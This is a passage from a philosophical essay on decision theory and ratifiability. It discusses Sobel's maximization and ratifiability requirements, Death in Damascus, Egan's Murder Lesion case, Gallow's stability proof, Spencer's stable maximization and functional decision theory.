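Sobel had argued in 1986 that staying in the seat was not ratifiable, but he was using Jeffrey's evidential test. The causal test uses the same credence in popcorn, 0.0125, to evaluate both acts. Going then scores −9.75 and staying is ratifiable, but going is ratifiable too, which is a problem.

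Going for popcorn is the better act if the man's credence that there is popcorn is above 0.4, since 10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6 and −5 × 0.4 both equal −2. His credence starts at 0.05, and choosing to go raises it to 0.95. In Damascus, staying is better if the man's credence that the book lists Aleppo is above 0.5. It starts at 0.26, and choosing to leave raises it to 0.9. In both cases, choosing to go moves the credence past the point where the better act changes. But choosing to go for popcorn is evidence that there is popcorn, which favors going, while choosing to go to Aleppo is evidence that the book lists Aleppo, which favors staying.

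The subliminal signal is not essential. Sobel suggested that the man might instead believe that the cinema's manager predicts very reliably and uses his predictions to sell as much popcorn and waste as little as possible. The manager then differs from Death only in his motives.

Ratifiability is not enough on its own. It would permit the man to go for popcorn while he is 95% sure that there is none, because going would change his mind. An agent could then make an act rational just by doing it. If the act must also maximize by his earlier beliefs, he has to stay in his seat. But maximizing by those beliefs already gives the right answer in the cinema case, so the case is no reason to require ratifiability as well.

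The ratifiability requirement is added because of cases like Damascus, where someone who maximizes beforehand acts against his own beliefs a moment later. Herlitz (2020), in *Stable and unstable choices*, argues that it is irrational to accept a decision method on which choosing a maximal option sometimes makes it no longer maximal. Herlitz was criticizing theories of distribution that give weight to the status quo, but maximizing by one's earlier beliefs has the same flaw in Damascus. Requiring both maximization and ratifiability avoids this flaw. If an option meets both requirements and the agent chooses it, it continues to meet them, because his new beliefs are the ones by which he could already ratify it.

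A causal theorist who requires only maximizing can answer, as Rabinowicz did about the two travellers, that the agent has no reason to be guided now by a belief he expects to be false. This is a good answer to someone who treats the later belief as a source of advice, but a weaker one if the question is whether the agent's action, once under way, fits what he believes. Sobel seems to have thought that it should, since his 1997 paper *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* describes a theory on which rational actions both maximize and are objects of ratifiable choices.

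### Deciding again and again

An agent who cares about stability might test the decision that looks best by making it, becoming confident that he will carry it out, and then evaluating his options again. If necessary, he makes a new decision. Mullen finds this picture of deliberation at the core of Sobel's 1983 and 1990 papers and of Weirich's later work. In Damascus the agent decides on Aleppo, then on Damascus, then on Aleppo again, until he has to act and carries out whichever decision he has reached by then.

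Richter complains that this wastes time. He puts the man in the desert at 10 a.m., four hours from either city, with the gates closing at 6 p.m. The man seems to have to stand in the heat changing his mind until 2 p.m., although he would be more comfortable if he just picked a city. Mullen replies that the heat is a reason to end deliberation early. This seems right, but the man would only reach an arbitrary result sooner.

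The philosopher John Cantwell raised a harder problem in 2010. If the man expects to revoke a decision to go to Aleppo, the decision is no longer evidence that he will go there, so it's no longer evidence about Death's plans. He can then ratify the decision, but only because he doesn't expect to carry it out.

Mullen developed the problem using the example of Jim, an agent who starts out 50% sure that he will go to Aleppo. Jim knows that he always makes the decision that looks best, and that he reconsiders only when his credences have changed significantly. How confident should he be that he will go to Aleppo if he decides to?

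If Jim's answer is more than 50%, deciding on Aleppo will make Damascus look better and he will change his mind, so he was too confident. If it is exactly 50%, the decision will not alter his credences. He will then have no reason to reconsider and will go to Aleppo, so he should have been much more confident. If it is less than 50%, deciding on Aleppo will make it look even better, and he will go. Whatever credence Jim has, it doesn't fit what he knows about himself. Mullen's solution is a more nuanced account of what epistemic rationality requires of someone who deliberates this way.

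Causal ratifiability avoids the problem because we test it by supposing that the agent actually does the act, not merely that he has decided to for now. But Jim's case shows that surviving reconsideration is a poor test of stability. With a credence of exactly 50%, he would keep his decision to go to Aleppo, yet if he knew for certain that he was going, he would rather be in Damascus.

### When no act qualifies

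If a rational act must both maximize and be ratifiable, the man in Damascus has no rational act. Leaving maximizes but isn't ratifiable, and staying fails both conditions. He still has to either leave or stay. It seems unfair to call him irrational whatever he does, and unhelpful when he is trying to decide where to go.

A theory that requires only maximizing avoids this problem whenever the number of options is finite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an option maximizes if no other option has greater utility, and any finite list contains at least one such option. Weirich also thought that a theory should cover every case. In the abstract of a 1988 paper, he objected that Harper's rule works only if the agent can freely use mixed options, and he looked for a "completely general method".

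Mixed options help less here than they did for Harper. The man can ratify tossing a fair coin if Death cannot foresee how it will land. But by his beliefs just before acting, tossing is worth 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5, and going to Aleppo is worth 0.74, so the toss doesn't maximize. The expected utility of a mix is an average of the utilities of the acts it might select, so it can be highest only if those acts tie for the highest. Tossing the coin therefore meets both requirements only for a man who has reached the deliberational equilibrium, where both cities are worth 0.5. Halpern's proof that a ratifiable option exists under certain conditions does not guarantee one that also maximizes.

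The Shell Game raises the same difficulty with more money at stake. An agent who thinks the three predictions equally likely maximizes by taking shell 2, worth $70 to him, but the only shell he can ratify is shell 1, worth about three cents. Shell 3, which Weirich favoured, meets neither requirement. Harper's mix of shells 2 and 3 is worth $60 beforehand, so it doesn't maximize either.

The best reply is that a standard for rational action need not be one that every agent can meet. Sobel described the problem of theory as explaining how rational actions reflect an agent's beliefs and preferences. An agent may have beliefs and preferences that no available action properly reflects. This fits well with his later diagnosis that "troublesome" credences or preferences make choices unratifiable, which locates the trouble in the agent's state of mind rather than in the theory.

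This is convincing when the man is 80% sure that he will stay. If he knows that he maximizes, he should see that he is about to leave, so he shouldn't be so confident. It is less convincing at the equilibrium, where his beliefs contain no mistake but he still can't ratify going to either city if he has no coin. The defender of both requirements then has to say that someone who has made no mistake may be left with no fully rational option. That isn't absurd. Someone who can have as many dollars as he names can't maximize, since he could always have named a larger number. But that person has infinitely many options, whereas the man in Damascus has only two.

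A theorist could add a fallback for such cases. An obvious one is to choose the act that fails fewer requirements. At p = 0.2 that is Aleppo, which fails one while Damascus fails two. But in the Shell Game, shells 1 and 2 each fail one, so the theorist must also decide which requirement matters more. The difference between $70 and three cents is a strong reason to give maximizing priority. But if maximizing takes priority in every such conflict, the theory will always recommend an act that maximizes by the agent's earlier beliefs. Ratifiability will then affect the recommendation only when several acts tie for the highest expected utility. Otherwise it will determine only whether the act he ought to do is fully rational.

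## Later work on unstable choices, 1997 to 2026

In 1997 Sobel still required a rational act both to maximize and to survive being chosen, and he attributed unratifiable choices to troublesome credences or troublesome preferences. The man in Damascus has troublesome credences, because his desire to live stays the same and only his opinion about Death's plans changes.

### Troublesome preferences

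Preferences cause similar trouble when they depend on what the agent does. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow describes someone who decides which of two embryos will develop into a person, and who thinks that only the interests of actual people count. If both lives would be worth living, she will be glad of whichever choice she makes. If both would be too painful to be worth living, she will wish she had picked the other embryo, whichever she picks, because the suffering that follows is actual, while the suffering she avoided was merely possible and counts for nothing. She will wish this even though she was never uncertain about any fact.

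In his 1997 paper, Sobel also defended a man called George, whose preferences run in a circle. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains how Sobel thought this could be reasonable. An agent's preferences "tout court" reflect how welcome each alternative would be, given his present beliefs. They can't form a circle, because they place everything on one scale. His pairwise preference between two alternatives is the one he would have on the supposition that one or the other will come about. This supposition differs from pair to pair, and the agent's beliefs may change with it.

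For example, suppose a landslide has closed one of three mountain passes, A, B or C, and a traveller thinks each is equally likely to be closed. Diverted traffic slows A if C is closed, B if A is closed, and C if B is closed. A clear pass is worth 2 to him, a slow one 1 and a closed one 0, so each is worth 1 on average. But if he supposes that he will take either A or B, he infers that C is closed, and he prefers B. By the same reasoning, he prefers C to B and A to C.

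This circle does not make George's choice unratifiable. He can take any of the three passes when all are available. *Money Pumps* (2001) is about the trouble he faces when a trader offers him the alternatives two at a time. Suppose he has x, and prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the exchange. After three exchanges he would have x again and be $3 poorer.

In the first version, the trader leaves for good as soon as George refuses an offer. George works backwards from the last exchange. If he had z, he would swap it for x, so accepting z would eventually leave him with x again and $3 poorer. He therefore pays a dollar to swap x for y and stops there, satisfied with the trade.

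Rabinowicz designed a second version, in which the trader makes three offers whatever happens and repeats any that George refuses. George will accept the last offer, whatever he has, because nothing comes afterwards. He knows this when he gets the second offer, so he accepts that too, because refusing would only leave him one step further back in the circle at the end, with something he likes less. The same is true of the first offer, so he trades three times and loses his $3.

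Sobel conceded that this pump ruins George because he reasons backwards. George would be safe if he could choose resolutely, by adopting a plan and keeping to it even when a later exchange looked better. Sobel thought that lacking this ability was a misfortune but not a fault. *Money-Pump Arguments* is more critical of resolute choice, and holds that its problems become apparent once someone spells it out in detail. Sobel's view of George would also fit the man in Damascus, who may have no rational act available through no fault of his own.

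### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan revived the debate over troublesome credences in 2007. In his Murder Lesion case, which Armendt quotes, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot, but a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. Mary is fairly confident that she won't shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion.

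Egan gave no exact probabilities. For illustration, let 80% of shooters and 20% of non-shooters have the lesion, and let Mary miss if and only if she has it. If s is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s. Then:

U(shoot) = 10 × (0.8 − 0.6s) − 10 × (0.2 + 0.6s) = 6 − 12s

At s = 0.1, shooting is worth 4.8, so according to causal decision theory she should shoot. But once she is sure that she is shooting, shooting is worth −6 and she would rather not. If she is sure that she is not shooting, shooting is worth 6 and she would rather shoot. She can therefore ratify neither act. The two acts tie at s = 0.5.

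Egan judged that it would be irrational for Mary to shoot, because you should not choose an option that "you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". He concluded that causal decision theory is false. Many readers share his intuition about Mary, but it may come partly from how the story is told. Egan described a miss as very bad, and readers can easily imagine something worse than −10. If a miss were worth −30, the tie would fall at s = 1/12, and at −40 or below Mary could ratify not shooting. Shooting would then be irrational under causal decision theory too, at least after she had thought about it.

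Armendt himself explains the intuition by saying that people who share it stop deliberating after one step. They see that leaning towards shooting is a sign of the lesion, which makes refraining look better. But leaning towards refraining is a sign that Mary has no lesion, which makes shooting look better again. Egan gave no reason to stop after the first step.

### Which beliefs should Mary use?

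Frank Arntzenius (2008), James Joyce (2012) and Armendt all give the deliberational equilibrium, here s = 0.5, an important place in their replies, but they disagree about whether Mary has to reach it.

Arntzenius held that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium. He asked how Mary, if she were ideally rational, could ever have had the wrong credences about her own choice. The gradual deliberation in the story serves only to show that an equilibrium exists. Arntzenius also treated acting while unsure of one's choice as performing a mixed option. On his view, if Mary shoots while 50% sure that she will shoot, she has carried out an even mix of shooting and refraining.

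Joyce reached the equilibrium through a rule that an agent must use all the relevant information she can get for free before she decides. In an unstable case, her own deliberation keeps producing more of it until her options tie. Once Mary's options tie, she may simply pick one. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Joyce thought Egan had misapplied causal decision theory by making agents commit before they had processed the free information.

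Armendt imposes neither requirement. On his view, causal decision theory evaluates Mary's options at each moment by her beliefs at that moment, and the rational act is the one that scores highest when deliberation ends. She should shoot if she has to act while s is 0.1 and refrain if she has to act while s is 0.7. Deliberating takes time and may have other drawbacks, so it can be reasonable to stop early. Someone who sees where the deliberation is heading can also skip the rest and pick.

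Armendt addresses the same question about timing as Sobel, though he doesn't mention him. For Armendt, the beliefs that count are whatever beliefs Mary has when she finishes deliberating. For Joyce, they are the beliefs she would have after using all the free evidence, and Arntzenius thinks these are the only beliefs a rational Mary has. All three hold that the beliefs she acquires by acting don't overrule a choice she made at the equilibrium. If Mary picks shooting at s = 0.5 and then learns that she is shooting, its value to her drops from 0 to −6. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act and thinks that agents in equilibrium avoid it, while Armendt and Joyce accept that Mary will have grounds for regret whichever act she picks.

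On Armendt's view, the right act for Mary may depend on when someone interrupts her. This is less strange than it sounds, since the right act often depends on how much evidence a person has had time to collect. But Joyce's rule better explains what has gone wrong when Mary has plenty of time, doesn't mind thinking, and still shoots at s = 0.1.

### Gallow's proof

Gallow calls a decision theory, rather than a decision, stable if its advice does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. A stable theory ranks options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Evidential decision theory is stable, but causal decision theory is not. Gallow sympathizes with people who want a stable theory, because a permission that lapses as soon as the agent uses it does not seem like a real permission.

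He proves that a stable theory must violate a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Suppose your choice has no effect on whether E is true, and two acts are equally rational on the supposition that E is false. According to the principle, the first act is then at least as rational as the second if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that E is true. In other words, when comparing the acts, you can ignore the circumstances in which they are equally rational.

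We can follow the proof in Damascus, with an infallible Death, survival worth 1 and death 0. The two cities are perfectly symmetrical, so a stable theory has to call them equally rational. Now add a 10% chance, whatever the man does, of an earthquake that kills everyone in Damascus and keeps Death busy there:

| | Earthquake | No earthquake, book lists Aleppo | No earthquake, book lists Damascus |
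|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If there is an earthquake, going to Aleppo is certainly better. If there isn't, the two choices are equally rational, as before. By the Sure Thing Principle, going to Aleppo is now the more rational choice.

In the next version there is no earthquake, but Death sometimes hands a case to a colleague, who tosses a coin to decide whether the man lives, whichever city he is in. The chance that the colleague is on duty is 20% given that the man goes to Aleppo and zero given that he stays, though the man's choice does not affect the rota. When the colleague is on duty, both cities are worth 0.5. Under the principle, we ignore that possibility, which leaves the original symmetrical problem. Going to Aleppo and staying are therefore equally rational.

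But the two versions have the same expected values. Given that the man goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 in the first version and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the second. Damascus is worth 0.9 in both. Given that he stays, Aleppo is worth 1 and Damascus 0 in both. Gallow assumes that a stable theory treats such problems alike for a risk-neutral agent, who should not care whether a value is certain or only expected. The theory therefore implies both that Aleppo is more rational and that it is not.

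Gallow's other main assumption is that an act is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. Both assumptions are hard to reject, so the choice is between stability and the principle. A theory that permits any act with a positive probability at some deliberational equilibrium gives up the principle. In the earthquake version, the man reaches equilibrium when he is about 56% sure that he will go to Aleppo, and the theory still permits him to go to either city. The earthquake seems to be a good reason to prefer Aleppo, so giving up the principle is more than a technical problem.

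Gallow cites Sobel's *Taking Chances* as a defence of orthodox causal decision theory. Sobel's pair of requirements isn't stable in Gallow's sense, because whether an act maximizes beforehand depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to do it. The proof therefore does not apply to the pair.

### Spencer's stable maximization

Spencer's *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019) comes closest to Sobel's position, although it cites *Taking Chances* only as a defence of expected value theory. An option stably maximizes a quantity if it scores highest both by the agent's present credences and by her credences given that she chooses it. When the quantity is causal expected utility, these two conditions are Sobel's requirements.

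Spencer argues for them on the grounds that a theory should be able to guide an agent. She can choose an act for the reason that it maximizes causal expected utility only if she would still be in a position to know this when she chose it. In unstable cases, she can't know both which act she will choose and that it maximizes.

Sobel's requirements leave such an agent without a rational act, but Spencer looks for another quantity to guide her. In his example, the Frustrater, an envelope contains $40 and two boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. She cannot randomize. Whatever she believes, the causal expected utilities of the boxes add up to 100, so at least one box has a higher expected utility than the envelope. Yet someone who takes a box will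 almost certainly find it empty. Spencer thinks she should take the envelope.

His rule gets this result by gradually reducing what the agent holds fixed. Causal expected utility holds fixed all the history that she can't influence. Spencer removes the most recent part of that history, then a little more, until some option stably maximizes the resulting quantity. If he removed everything, including the laws of nature, the quantity would be evidential expected utility. In the Frustrater, once the prediction is no longer held fixed, neither are the contents of the boxes. Each box is then worth about nothing, so the envelope has the highest value. Under the same rule, Mary should not shoot, and the man should stay in Damascus if travel is costly.

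Spencer could have used evidential expected utility in every unstable case, but he thinks that would go too far. In a more complicated example, the agent points to one of two boxes, one of which holds $100, and gets $5 extra for using her right hand. A minion who wants her to lose predicted which box she would choose and filled the boxes accordingly. If a very reliable predictor expected her to use her right hand, she faces a minion who is right 90% of the time; otherwise, she faces one who is right half the time. Using her left hand would be good news, since she could then expect about $50 rather than $15, but it wouldn't change which minion she faces. Spencer's rule stops short of the evidential theory and recommends the right hand.

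The example also reveals a weakness in Spencer's rule, which he reports would favour the left hand if the minions had made their predictions before the other predictor did. It is hard to see why the order should matter to someone choosing today, and Spencer suggests that a different way of reducing what she holds fixed may be better. His solution for unstable cases is promising but less secure than his argument that an act should still maximize once the agent has chosen it.

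### Holding the prediction fixed

Functional decision theory, a newer rival to both causal and evidential theory, rejects an assumption that all causal theorists share. Under this theory, an agent should ask what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different result. In that case, a predictor who had worked out what the procedure does would also have made a different prediction.

If Death is infallible, the man's life is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000, defenders of functional decision theory consider it obvious that he should stay. Death will be wherever he goes, so all he can save is the fare. In their theory, supposing a different choice always means supposing a different entry in Death's book, so the instability disappears, and so does Sobel's question about timing.

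They also have a strong objection to the equilibrium. A causal maximizer ties when he is 49.95% sure that he will leave, and each city is then worth $499,500 to him. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a coin whose fall Death can't foresee. Paying to toss it is worth $499,499, so he refuses and goes to certain death, although the dollar would have bought him an even chance of survival. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help him. Whatever he believes, at least one city is worth at least as much to him as a free toss, so he can never ratify paying for one.

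A causal theorist can answer that the book is already complete and that nothing the man does will change it. Defenders of functional decision theory also have to explain what would be true if a procedure gave a result that it logically can't give, and they admit that they have no satisfactory general account of this. But the coin is harder to explain away than the $1,000 fare, because the man knows that people who buy it survive half the time and that people who don't never survive.

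### Recent work

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds the same instability in a version of Newcomb's problem that adds a bet on whether the predictor was right. An agent who tentatively decides to take one box becomes more confident that she will, and then does better by taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong. The paper mentions a proposal by Spencer and Ian Wells, similar to Spencer's requirement about guidance, to disallow decision rules that rely on quantities to which the agent lacks "stable access". The paper itself, however, concludes that the scenario is impossible.

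Sobel's question would matter much less if every unstable problem were impossible, but instability can arise without an elaborate predictor. Armendt notes that many games are unstable. A footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who reads him well has reason to shoot right as soon as he notices that he is about to shoot left.

Ratifiability still has defenders. Patryk Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, according to its abstract on PhilArchive, considers cases in which gathering free evidence is itself a sign of something the agent can't influence. Ordinary causal decision theory may forbid her to look at the evidence in such cases. He argues that, under plausible assumptions, a minimal theory with a ratifiability requirement does better.
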